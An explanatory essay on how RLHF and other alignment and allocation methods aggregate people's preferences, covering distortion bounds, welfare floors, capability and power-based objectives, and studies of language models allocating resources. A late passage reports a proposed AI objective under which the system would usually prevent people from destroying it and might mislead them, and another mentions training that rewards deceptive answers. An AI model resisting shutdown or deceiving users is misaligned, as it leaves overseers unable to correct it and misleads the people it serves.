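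The result changes when people sometimes pick the response they like less. Suppose each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, picking y over y′ with probability σ(β × (u(y) − u(y′))), where u is that person's utility and β measures how strongly their choices depend on it. The sixty have a utility gap of only 0.1 between the two responses, so they often pick the one they like less, while the forty have a gap of 0.9 and rarely do.

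| Choice sharpness β | How often y wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43.1% |
| 5 | 37.8% |
| 10 | 43.9% |
| 16 | 49.9% |
| 20 | 52.8% |
| No errors | 60% |

Once β reaches 10, the forty almost never choose y. Overall, y is then chosen more often than y′ only if the sixty pick it more than five times out of six, which requires β above 10 × ln 5, or about 16.1. Below that, RLHF ranks y′ higher, as a sum-ranker would.

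Comparison data contains information about how strongly people hold their preferences only because people make more errors when they care less. A developer who hires more careful raters may therefore learn less about total utility. The information is also hard to interpret, because a careful rater with weak preferences makes the same choices as a careless one with strong preferences. Halpern and colleagues add that many prominent developers replace split votes with the majority's answer before fitting the reward. The fitted reward then ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority vote (the Copeland rule), and the size of each majority no longer matters.

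### How much total utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average that a method achieves. A distortion of 5 means that the method can end up with a fifth of what was possible. They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same β. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

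(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

for every number of responses, however many people take part. Without the penalty for changing the model's behaviour, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this number. For large β, it is at least about β, or twice the minimum.

| β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
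| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 |

The minimum comes from the shape of σ, which is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. When β is 10, a utility gap of 0.01 moves a person's choice probability about 0.025 away from an even chance. Across a hundred people with that gap, these shifts add up to about 2.5. One person with a gap of 1 has as much utility at stake as all hundred combined, but their choice probability can move by only 0.5, a fifth as much.

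To see the full effect of this difference, suppose 4.8% of people value response a at 1 and all other responses at 0, while everyone else values a at 0 and the others at 0.01. With β at 10, a wins almost exactly half of its comparisons with each other response, and the other responses split their comparisons with one another evenly. The average utility of a is five times that of any other response, but nothing in the data distinguishes it from the rest. If there are many responses, a method can only guess which one has the highest average utility.

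**Nash learning from human feedback** achieves the minimum. It skips the reward model and treats training as a game between two language models, each scored by how often people prefer its responses to the other's. The goal is the equilibrium, a model that no other permitted model beats on average. If one majority prefers response a to b, another prefers b to c, and a third prefers c to a, the equilibrium model gives each of the three responses some of the time. If one response beats every other, and nothing limits how far the model may change, it always gives that response.

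Nash learning's bound holds because no rival beats the equilibrium model, including the model with the highest average utility. The flattening of σ can therefore hide that model's advantage only once, whereas this effect enters the argument for RLHF twice. Nash learning has the best worst case, but it can still choose badly. When β is 20, y beats y′ in the earlier example, so Nash learning chooses y, as RLHF does, and gets 40 instead of 70.

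The penalty in the third step can make RLHF's distortion grow exponentially with β. For example, suppose β is 10 and two people in 10,000 value response b at 1 and responses a and c at 0. The rest value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve c, which almost always beats both a and b. Because of those two people, c beats b very slightly less often than it beats a, so b gets a higher reward than a. If the original model almost never produces c, and the penalty keeps c rare, RLHF moves the model towards b, whose average utility is 0.0002, and away from a, whose average is about 0.1.

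That exponential distortion depends on a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the model tends to produce. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens without one. Oko and colleagues show that, without a mismatch, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible distortion, provided that developers limit how extreme the fitted rewards can be. In a representative case with a mismatch, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to β and to the logarithm of the largest mismatch. Developers can therefore avoid the worst results by collecting comparisons of the model's own outputs. RLHF can approximate the sum better than the exponential bound suggested, although a constant factor in a worst-case bound may still mean a large loss for the people affected.

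### Getting closer to the sum

*The Sign Estimator* aims to recover the ranking by average utility. It shows that, for responses whose features follow a normal distribution, RLHF in effect averages people's utilities but gives less weight to those whose choices are most predictable, who tend to be the people who care most. The sign estimator replaces the usual loss function with one that counts how often the reward model agrees with the raters' choices and ignores the size of the difference in reward.

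This works if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that for every group whose utilities are above the average by some amount, an equally large group is below it by the same amount. The majority then always prefers the response with the higher average utility. The sixty-forty example isn't symmetric. The average utility gap between y and y′ is −0.3, and the sixty are 0.4 above that while the forty are 0.6 below. If the majority prefers y, the sign estimator chooses it.

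*The Sign Estimator* criticises RLHF with an example in which 70% of people slightly like an option, 30% strongly dislike it, and RLHF picks it. The sign estimator picks it too, because with only two options both methods follow the majority. Its benefit comes from fitting many responses at once. In a simulation that used AI personas based on real people and didn't assume symmetry, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% of comparisons to 8%. The sign estimator matches sum-ranking only where intense minorities are balanced by equally intense minorities on the other side.

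Another approach gives different people different responses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to a list of groups that may overlap, such as students and people over sixty. Their method learns a single policy that considers which groups a user belongs to. As more people provide comparisons, the policy's distortion for every group on the list, measured against the best fixed mix of responses for that group, approaches the same minimum. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response and the policy can give it to them, the group loses almost nothing.

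Brodkey and colleagues tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning it got roughly 78% of the utility it could have had from its best fixed mix. Their method reduced the distortion to 1.08, which raised that share to roughly 93%. The method approximates sum-ranking within each group. It doesn't add up utility across groups, so a developer can use it without deciding whether students' gains outweigh other people's losses. However, the developer has to choose the groups in advance, and a minority left out of that choice gets no guarantee of its own.

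### What one comparison per person conceals

A developer who cares about equality needs to know how utilities are spread across people, and one comparison from each person isn't enough to show this. Suppose people judge answers by whether they are formal or casual and detailed or brief. A person's utility for an answer is the sum of 1 for each feature they like and −1 for each they dislike.

| Population | Formal, detailed answer | Formal, brief answer |
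|---|---|---|
| Half like formal and detailed, half like casual and brief | 2 for half, −2 for half | 0 for everyone |
| Half like formal and brief, half like casual and detailed | 0 for everyone | 2 for half, −2 for half |

Both answers have an average utility of 0 in both populations, so a sum-ranker is indifferent between them. Someone who wants to protect the worst-off prefers the brief answer in the first population and the detailed one in the second. But in both populations, every comparison between two answers splits evenly, because people either disagree in equal numbers or don't care and choose at random.

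Asking each person two questions would distinguish the two populations, because people who prefer formal answers also prefer detailed ones in the first population and brief ones in the second. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove that when utilities are weighted sums of a response's features, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences, given enough people and a wide enough range of comparisons. A single comparison is also enough if people report whether their preference is strong, for almost any definition of "strong". A developer could then maximise the sum of utilities, their product or some other social welfare function, so the richer data supports welfarism without committing anyone to sum-ranking.

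Ge and colleagues also prove that one comparison per person is enough to maximise the sum in their model. This is consistent with the earlier impossibility result because they give everyone's list of feature weights the same overall length. They thereby assume that everybody cares equally strongly overall, so someone who cares little about one feature must care more about others. This assumption provides the interpersonal comparison that the choices lack. If some people care more than others about all of the AI's responses, the method will miss that difference.

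Collecting a second comparison from each rater need not be expensive. Developers often discard the records of who made each choice, so a thousand comparisons by one rater are treated as if they came from a thousand people. But keeping the records helps only if the aggregation method uses them. Gölz and colleagues show that even with several comparisons per person, their lower bound still applies to RLHF, Nash learning and any other method that rarely picks a response that loses to every other response.

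Siththaranjan and colleagues try to detect disagreement without such records. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores, and a cautious developer can rank responses by the low end of that range. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25.1% of the time. Ranking by the lowest 1% of scores from one version of their method reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

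This replaces sum-ranking with something close to the minimum rule, although the conflict in the experiment was between two sets of instructions rather than between people with different interests. The method also assumes that scores for different responses vary independently. It can't distinguish the two populations in the table, because their single comparisons are identical.

### Rankings that change when nobody's utility does

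RLHF's ranking of two responses can depend on more than people's utilities for those two, which welfarism forbids. Suppose we add a third response, z, to the sixty-forty example, and people choose without error. The sixty rate z at 0.3, below both y and y′. Of the forty, 25 rate it at 0, also below both, and 15 rate it at 0.5, above y but below y′. So 85% of people prefer y to z, and everyone prefers y′ to z.

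| Responses in the pool | Borda score of y | Borda score of y′ |
|---|---|---|
| y, y′, z | (60 + 85)/2 = 72.5 | (40 + 100)/2 = 70 |
| y, y′, z and a paraphrase of z | (60 + 85 + 85)/3 = 76.7 | (40 + 100 + 100)/3 = 80 |

Adding a reworded copy of a response that nobody likes best puts y′ ahead of y, though nobody's utility for y or y′ has changed. In the welfarism theorem's terms, the method violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Halpern and colleagues note that such near-duplicates are common in practice, because language models tend to produce many versions of the same few answers.

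Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang propose a repair that weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closest to it. The two versions of z then share the weight that z had alone, and y leads again by 72.5 to 70. The guarantee requires that small changes to a response change people's preferences only slightly, and somebody still has to decide how to measure similarity. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) instead addresses duplicates with worst-case bounds that depend on the number of features, not the number of responses.

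Weighting the responses removes one departure from welfarism but not all of them. If all forty people rated z at 0.5, y′ would lead by 70 to 60 with only one version of z in the pool, whereas y wins if z is absent. The repair doesn't serve sum-ranking either. In the first example it restores y, whose total is 40, ahead of y′, whose total is 70. Nash learning and the sign estimator also keep y ahead there however many copies of z there are, because y beats every other response directly. (Near-copies can still affect Nash learning in other cases.)

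Raters can exploit the same weakness. With one version of z in the pool, the 25 people who like it least could falsely say they prefer it to y. The Borda score of y would fall from 72.5 to 60, and y′, which they like best, would win with 70. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a defence proposed by Kleine Buening and colleagues that leaves raters little to gain from such lies.

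Real reward models have another problem, because training can't set each score independently. The models calculate every score from the same parameters, which lets them score responses that nobody has rated. For example, a very crude model might calculate reward as a fixed number times the length of the response. If everyone prefers a one-page answer to a two-page answer that contains a mistake, and a ten-page answer to both, the best fit rewards length, because that gets the two comparisons with the ten-page answer right. The model therefore scores the two-page answer above the one-page answer, even though everyone prefers the one-page answer.

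A better reward model would detect the mistake, but the problem isn't limited to crude models. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that, for the Bradley–Terry loss and many others, a reward that is a weighted sum of features can reverse a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues note that standard RLHF can fail in this way even when every person's own utilities are weighted sums of the same features. The reward is fitted to all the comparisons together, so those that are more numerous or involve larger differences in features can outweigh a unanimous one. Later work extended the result to more flexible reward models. These theorems show that reversals are possible, but not how often they happen in the large reward models that companies use.

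Such a model violates the Pareto principle even when everyone strictly prefers the same response. The length-based reward also violates Pareto indifference, since it gives different scores to two answers of different lengths that are equally good for everyone. A target can therefore fail to be welfarist without anyone having decided that something besides utility matters. If each response could have its own score, the model would respect unanimous preferences, because the Borda rule does, but it could not score a new response.

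### From ratings to conduct

None of these methods settles whether the trained model will be a consequentialist. Raters compare the model's responses, and they may judge a response by its likely results or by whether it breaks a rule. If they judge by results, they usually have to guess what the results will be. *RLHS* (2025) argues that relying on these guesses can reward a model for deceptive answers that look good at the time. It proposes simulating what happens after the user gets the answer, then collecting the feedback. This makes the training signal more consequentialist, whether the developer adds up people's scores or combines them another way.

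A model may not make choices the way its developer does. A developer might use the sum of utilities to decide which responses to reward, and the model might learn from those rewards never to lie. But the ratings fit a goal of reducing lies just as well as a constraint against lying, unless they cover a case in which one lie would prevent several others.

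## Systems that allocate among many people

A model that answers questions can give each user a different answer, but a hospital with one donated kidney can't give it to two patients. Suppose patient P would live 17 years with the kidney and 5 without it, while patient Q would live 10 with it and 2 without. P has waited one year for a transplant and Q has waited four. If we treat years of life as utility and list P's first, giving the kidney to P leads to (17, 2) and giving it to Q leads to (5, 10).

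| Rule | Kidney to P | Kidney to Q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 19 | 15 | P |
| Product | 34 | 50 | Q |
| Minimum | 2 | 5 | Q |
| Longest wait | 1 year | 4 years | Q |

A system in charge of this decision has to combine the two claims. Refusing to choose leads to (5, 2), which helps nobody and denies one of the patients a transplant. But the system doesn't have to add utilities. The product and the minimum use the same utilities as the sum, and both rank Q higher. The waiting-time rule isn't welfarist, because it ignores utilities. If the patients' waiting times were swapped, it would select P, although the two utility vectors would be the same.

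Real policies mix these ideas. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) lists maximising benefit, equal treatment and priority to the worst off among the main principles for allocating scarce medical resources. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes kidney policies as generally aiming to maximise the benefits of transplants while reducing racial and socioeconomic disparities. Identifying those disparities requires information about patients' race and socioeconomic status, which a utility vector does not contain.

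### The welfare function inside a prediction

Developers often build an allocator without choosing a welfare function. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a school with money to help some of its students pass an exit exam. The school trains a model on past programmes to predict which students would benefit, and admits students based on its predictions. Accurate predictions may help many students pass, but they do not measure how much passing is worth to each student. Some of the chosen students may decline their places, and others, who are competing for places, have a reason to make themselves look qualified.

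Rosenfeld and Xu propose that designers of such systems should aim at

welfare = average of w(x) × u(x, y; π),

where x stands for a person's features, y for the fact that the model predicts, and u for the person's utility under the allocation policy π. A policymaker chooses the weight w(x). Ordinary accuracy is a special case in which everyone has a weight of 1 and gets a utility of 1 from a correct prediction and 0 from a wrong one. A developer who maximises accuracy is therefore already adding up utilities, on the assumption that a correct prediction is worth the same to everyone.

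That assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a correct prediction is worth 1 to each of 90 students and 20 to each of 10 others. A model that predicts correctly for only the 90 has 90% accuracy and produces a total value of 90. A model that predicts correctly for 60 of them and all of the 10 has 70% accuracy and produces a total value of 260.

Rosenfeld and Xu want machine learning researchers to treat welfare as a core principle, alongside concerns such as how well a model generalises to new data. They argue that a learning system used where people compete for something scarce helps allocate it, whether or not anyone intended this. This is a good argument against the idea that accuracy is neutral. It also supports giving such systems an explicit aim, but that aim need not be a weighted sum of people's welfare.

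A policymaker can't express a dislike of inequality with fixed weights. To rank utilities of (2, 2) above (3, 1), they have to give the second person more weight, but to rank (2, 2) above (1, 3), they have to give the first person more. Weights that depend on income also raise a question about welfarism, because two societies with the same utilities can get different rankings if different people are poor.

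### Limits on harm in impact space

The August 2026 paper *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows how to add protections for individuals and groups to a utilitarian target. It assumes that each person's utility for an option is a weighted sum of the option's features.

Suppose a food charity's system decides which of two shelters gets each delivery, and two staff members, Ann and Ben, have judged past cases. Ann gives a shelter 3 points for each unit of need and 1 for each unit of closeness, while Ben gives 1 for need and 2 for closeness. There are two equally common kinds of case. In both, one shelter is 4 units farther away than the other, but it is 4 units needier in the first kind and 8 units needier in the second.

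The paper compares a model with one that tosses a coin in every case. The model's impact is

ψ = average of α × (p − ½),

where α lists how far one option exceeds the other in each feature, and p is the probability that the model chooses that option. A model that always picks the needier shelter has an impact of (3, −2). Compared with coin tosses, its deliveries go to shelters that are on average 3 units needier and 2 units farther away. To get a person's welfare, we multiply each part of the impact by the weight they give that feature and add the results. Ann gets 3 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 7, and Ben gets 1 × 3 − 2 × 2 = −1.

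Welfare depends on a model's parameters in a complicated way, but it is a linear function of the impact. The paper's main theorem shows that the possible impacts form a convex set with flat sides, so any mixture of two possible impacts is also possible. A single model can produce any impact inside the set and come arbitrarily close to any on its boundary. Finding the model with the highest total welfare is therefore a linear optimisation problem, which computers solve efficiently. The problem stays linear if the developer adds a limit such as "nobody's welfare may fall below 0".

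| Lowest welfare allowed | First kind of case | Second kind of case | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | needier shelter | needier shelter | 7 | −1 | 6 |
| 0 | coin toss | needier shelter | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | nearer shelter | needier shelter | 3 | 1 | 4 |

No model can give both of them more than 1, so the minimum rule, with ties broken by the total, would also choose the last row.

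A floor works like extra weight for the people it protects. With a floor of 0, the best model also maximises Ann's welfare plus twice Ben's. But the extra weight depends on the circumstances. If the first kind of case never came up, Ben would be at 0 without help and would need no extra weight. Floors can therefore protect whoever is doing badly, which weights fixed in advance can't do.

The paper describes three other limits:

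- **A group floor** applies to the weighted total welfare of a group, so some of its members may still lose.
- **A public-spirit limit** lets people lose, compared with some reference model, if the average gain is large enough. It requires (1 − γ) × the person's loss to be at most γ × the average gain, where γ is between 0 and 1. Suppose nine people gain 2 each and a tenth loses. A sum-ranker accepts any loss below 18. With γ at 0.5, the tenth person may lose at most about 1.6, and with γ at 0 they may lose nothing.
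- **An externality limit** restricts how far serving one person may lower the average welfare of everyone else. If one person gains 20 and nine lose 1 each, the total rises by 11, but a limit of 0.5 forbids the change. This guards against a single utility monster but not against two. If two people gain 20 each and eight lose 1 each, the average for everyone except either one of the winners still rises.

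The table shows which parts of utilitarianism a developer gives up by adding each limit.

| Limit | Sum-ranking | Welfarism | Consequentialism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fixed utility floor for everyone | dropped | kept | kept |
| Floor relative to a coin toss or another model | dropped | dropped | kept |
| Group floor | dropped | dropped if membership depends on other facts | kept |
| Public-spirit limit with γ below 1 | dropped | dropped | kept |
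| Externality limit | dropped | dropped | kept |

Every limit drops sum-ranking because it can rule out the option with the highest total.

A floor set at a fixed level of utility is compatible with welfarism, because a system can then compare outcomes by checking the floor and adding up utilities. A floor of "no worse than a coin toss" isn't welfarist because, like uplift, it depends on what people would otherwise have had. Such a limit violates the welfarism theorem's independence condition, since the ranking of two outcomes depends on a third. The departure from welfarism is mild, because within any one situation the system still uses only utilities, and none of these limits makes it choose an outcome that everyone likes less than an alternative.

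A target with any of these limits is still consequentialist, because the limits restrict only the average results of a model's choices, and the model may choose any act that produces those results. With a floor of 0, the charity's system may override Ben in half of the cases of the first kind if it decides the other half his way. If the system could meet his floor only by lying to a shelter's manager, the floor would be a reason to lie.

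### Whose welfare the limits protect

In the food example, the floors protect Ann and Ben and do nothing directly for the people in the shelters. The same is true of the paper's kidney data, in which respondents chose between patients who differed in expected years gained, years spent waiting, obesity, weekly working hours and number of elderly dependants. The utilities in the vector belong to the respondents, and a respondent suffers "harm" when the system decides against their judgement more than coin tosses would.

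A target like this can be welfarist about the respondents without being welfarist about the patients. If respondents favour people who have waited longer, the system will too, even when the patients have the same number of years at stake. A developer who wants to guarantee something to patients has to include the patients' own utilities in the calculation. Floors for respondents make more sense when the system advises the same sort of people who judged it.

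The researchers applied the framework to four sets of real choices. Respondents in the kidney data made about 400 comparisons each, and 19 people connected with the charity 412 Food Rescue made 45 each. The other data came from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment with trolley problems about whom to save, and from 2,387 people who compared language model responses. In the language model data, some people did worse under both total welfare maximisation and RLHF than they would have under coin tosses. Floors removed these losses, but average welfare fell as the floor rose. Most of this fall was due to a few people whose floors were hard to meet.

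They also measured the welfare lost under random dictatorship, a rule that doesn't compare utilities between people at all. The system picks a random person for each case and decides as that person would, so nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. RLHF approaches this rule if people choose without error, each person is equally likely to judge any case, and the training cases match the ones the model will face. The table shows how much of the highest possible total welfare the rule loses. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a case, so a split of 83% to 17% has a margin of 0.66.

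| Choices about | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Language model responses | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food deliveries | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which features should count in an option's favour but disagreed about how much each should count. They disagreed more deeply about trolley problems, and the rule performed worst on those.

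All of these figures depend on how well the researchers estimated each person's preferences. Their model predicted 87.8% of kidney choices that it hadn't seen, but only 60.1% of choices in the trolley problems, where guessing would get 50%. A floor based on the trolley data would therefore protect preferences that people may not have. The assumption that features add up seems less of a problem. Letting a feature's value change more steeply at some levels than at others improved predictions only for kidneys, where a system that ignored this would lose about 1% of total welfare.

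### Opportunities instead of utilities

As an alternative to welfarism, Sen looked at what people are able to do and be. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, apply this idea to AI, relying mainly on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's version. They distinguish functionings, the things a person actually does or is, from capabilities, the functionings a person could choose. Someone who is fasting eats as little as someone who is starving, but the person fasting could choose to eat. They also stress that people need the right conditions to turn a resource into a capability. A bicycle, for example, is much more useful to someone in the Netherlands than to someone in a desert.

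This approach can judge the school's programme differently. Suppose two students fail the exam and are equally content with their lives, but one turned down a place in the programme and the other was never offered one. A welfarist who measures utility by contentment considers them equally well off. A capability theorist thinks the second student lacked an opportunity that the first had. Rosenfeld and Xu mention that students may decline places, but mainly as a way the programme could waste resources.

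Rosenfeld and Xu call the alternatives to their approach, including Sen's, complementary. This seems to understate the conflict, because the two approaches will sometimes favour different students. A developer could replace u in the formula with capabilities, but the formula would then no longer measure how far people get what they want. Capability theorists also have to say which capabilities matter and how much of each is enough. Nussbaum lists ten central ones and wants governments to secure a threshold level of each for everyone, but Ratti and Graves concede that it isn't clear where the threshold lies.

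### A score for people's power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid such a list by counting every goal that a person might have. Their proposed objective has several layers:

1. **Capability for one goal.** The AI system estimates the probability that a person would attain a given goal if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. It uses a model of how people behave, including their mistakes.
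2. **Individual power.** It raises these capabilities to a power ζ greater than 1, adds them up over all possible goals, and takes the logarithm to base 2. Someone who can attain any one of four goals for certain has 2 bits of power. If they had only an even chance of attaining whichever goal they chose, and ζ is 2, the sum would be 4 × 0.25 = 1, which gives 0 bits.
3. **The group's present power.** It combines the individual powers I into the score P = −log₂(sum of 2^(−ξI)), where ξ measures aversion to inequality.
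4. **Long-term power.** It combines these scores over time, with less weight on later periods and extra protection against bad ones.
5. **Uncertainty.** It combines the possible futures cautiously, so that gains in a good future count for less than losses in a bad one.

The system then favours actions that lead to more long-term power, without always taking the top-scoring one, because the measure may be wrong.

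The formula for aggregating across people strongly favours equality. When ξ is 1, three ways of dividing 4 bits between two people get very different scores.

| Powers in bits | Sum of 2^(−I) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0.5 | 1 |
| (3, 1) | 0.625 | 0.68 |
| (4, 0) | 1.0625 | −0.09 |

If two people have 1 bit each, the score is 0. Taking away one person's last bit makes the score negative, however much power the other gains. But this protection weakens as more people benefit. Three people with 1 bit each score −0.58, while two people with 5 bits each and a third with 0 score −0.09, so two people's gains can justify one person's loss. With ξ at 3, at least eight people would have to gain to justify that loss.

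Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms, several of which also appear in arguments for adding utilities. The score must treat people alike and rise with anyone's power. The ranking of two situations must not depend on people whose power is the same in both, and it must not change when everyone's goals are delayed equally. A simple sum of everyone's bits meets these conditions, but Heitzig and Potham rule it out by also requiring that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one count as an improvement.

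Another axiom requires the group's present power to depend only on the list of individual powers. This has the same form as welfarism, with power in place of utility. The objective isn't welfarist, because two outcomes can give people the same utilities but different amounts of power. The objective is consequentialist, because the system chooses actions by the power they are likely to produce.

Replacing utility with power avoids the objection about adaptive preferences. Teaching people to want less doesn't increase the number of goals they could attain, so lowering their expectations doesn't advance the system's objective. A cheerful person with a severe disability still counts as disadvantaged if the disability limits what they can do. The system also doesn't need to know what people want, so it doesn't have to infer their preferences from their choices.

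Heitzig and Potham also say that their measure avoids utility monsters, because a capability always lies between 0 and 1. This bound prevents anyone from gaining influence through enormous utilities, but people still differ in how much power they get from resources. If Ann gets 1 bit of power from each hour of computing time and Max gets 0.1, then with ξ = 1 the formula gives Max 7.9 of 12 hours, though he ends up with less than 1 bit.

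Other objections to welfarism carry over, because the score still depends only on one number per person. If a thief and a volunteer bring about the same distribution of power, the outcomes are equally good, whatever anyone owned or promised. The problem about liberty also returns. One rule might let two people each choose what they themselves read, while another lets each choose what the other reads. If the system treats every combination of reading choices as a possible goal, both rules give both people the same power, so the score doesn't distinguish personal liberty from mutual control.

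Ignoring people's preferences creates further problems. Choosing among four breakfast cereals gives a person 2 bits, and so does choosing among four careers, unless the developer divides up the possible goals differently, which raises again the question that Nussbaum's list was meant to answer. The system may also sacrifice something that everybody wants in order to expand options that nobody wants. Kaplow and Shavell's argument applies because the score varies continuously and doesn't depend on utilities.

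Heitzig and Potham expect many good effects, such as the system keeping commitments, asking for confirmation before irreversible actions and not overwhelming people with choices. For someone who chooses somewhat unreliably (a β of 2 in the Boltzmann model) and with ζ at 2, it would offer about six options. But they also expect that it would usually prevent people from destroying it, because its users would permanently lose the power it gives them. It might also mislead people about one another's behaviour where accurate beliefs would make their goals harder to attain.

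Heitzig and Potham question whether such effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase human power as the system measures it. This reply depends on the measure being right, which someone who objects to the deception would dispute. A developer could answer that objection by adding a constraint against lying, but not by adjusting ξ. Heitzig and Potham have so far analysed only simple cases mathematically. They call for independent attempts to find flaws in the approach and for a debate about whether AI systems should pursue rewards or human power.

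### How language models allocate

A company can also ask a general-purpose language model to allocate things without giving it a welfare function. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested 20 models in this role. In each of 63 simulations, a model distributed 50 tasks among 12 recipients, which were smaller language models of varying ability. If a recipient failed, the allocator could reassign the task.

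The researchers measured efficiency as successes divided by the cost of the recipients' answers. They measured fairness as 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient got, so equal shares score 1. The overall score is the product of the two, averaged over the simulations. They also tested some simple rules.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
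| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the highest-scoring model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| One of the most efficient recipients so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian orientation, but they use "utilitarian" to describe a preference for output over equal shares. In the experiment, a task counts as a work opportunity, so a recipient with more tasks has more welfare. By that measure, every division of a fixed number of tasks gives the same total welfare, and a sum-ranker would be indifferent among them.

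The models weren't very good at maximising output either. The most efficient one scored 69.46, little more than half the simple efficiency rule's score, and random choice scored higher overall than 15 of the 20 models. Some of the inequality may therefore reflect poor judgement. Shi and colleagues found that several of the strongest chat models relied too much on the recipients' initial ratings and too little on their results.

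The models' choices also depended on the prompt. DeepSeek-V3's fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45 when it could give only a one-sentence explanation. Promising rewards for equal distribution and threatening penalties for inequality each raised fairness by an average of 0.08 across ten models.

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 208 short cases, each with two medically defensible options that favoured different ethical principles. All the models tended to put justice ahead of benefiting the patient, respecting the patient's autonomy and avoiding harm. They treated justice mainly as distributing resources equally, and gave much less weight to medical need.

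Equal resources can leave people with very unequal utilities, since a sicker patient may need more treatment to end up as well off as others. A model that ignores how ill people are is therefore not following the minimum rule or maximising the sum or product of utilities. The models favoured justice most when a committee decided, and gave more weight to benefit when clinicians decided and to autonomy when patients did. The researchers identified the decision-maker from the text of each case, so other differences between the cases may explain some of this effect.

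*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) found that language models, unlike people, rarely expressed indecision between patients, even when they could choose a coin toss. A sum-ranker has no reason to prefer the coin when both patients would benefit equally, but anyone persuaded by Diamond's example does. The models' priorities also differed starkly from people's, though training on a few examples of human decisions often reduced both differences.

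In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge allocations as recipients. In a typical case, four pirates divide ten items of treasure, and the model is asked whether its own share is acceptable or whether it would swap with someone else. Each model answered the same questions as 150 human participants and matched their answers between 55% and 67% of the time. Agreement was highest when the share was very small or very large. Models were stricter than people about most kinds of allocation, but more willing to accept envy-free ones, in which nobody prefers another person's share to their own. They almost never accepted a swap that would help someone else but leave themselves worse off, whereas people sometimes did.

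Envy-freeness isn't a welfarist standard, because it depends on how people value each other's shares as well as their own. Suppose Ann and Ben each value their own share at 5, and Ben wouldn't want Ann's. Ann envies Ben if she values his share at 8 but not if she values it at 4, yet the utilities are (5, 5) in both cases. A preference for envy-free shares is therefore no evidence for maximizing the sum, the product or the minimum of utilities. People who judge their own shares strictly may also use another standard when dividing things among strangers.

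A researcher has to know the recipients' utilities to identify a model's welfare function from its choices. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that people's exact valuations are often unknown and that economists haven't agreed on how to model their utilities. A researcher can avoid this problem by stating the utilities and then varying one thing at a time, either how a fixed total is distributed or another fact, such as who has waited longest.
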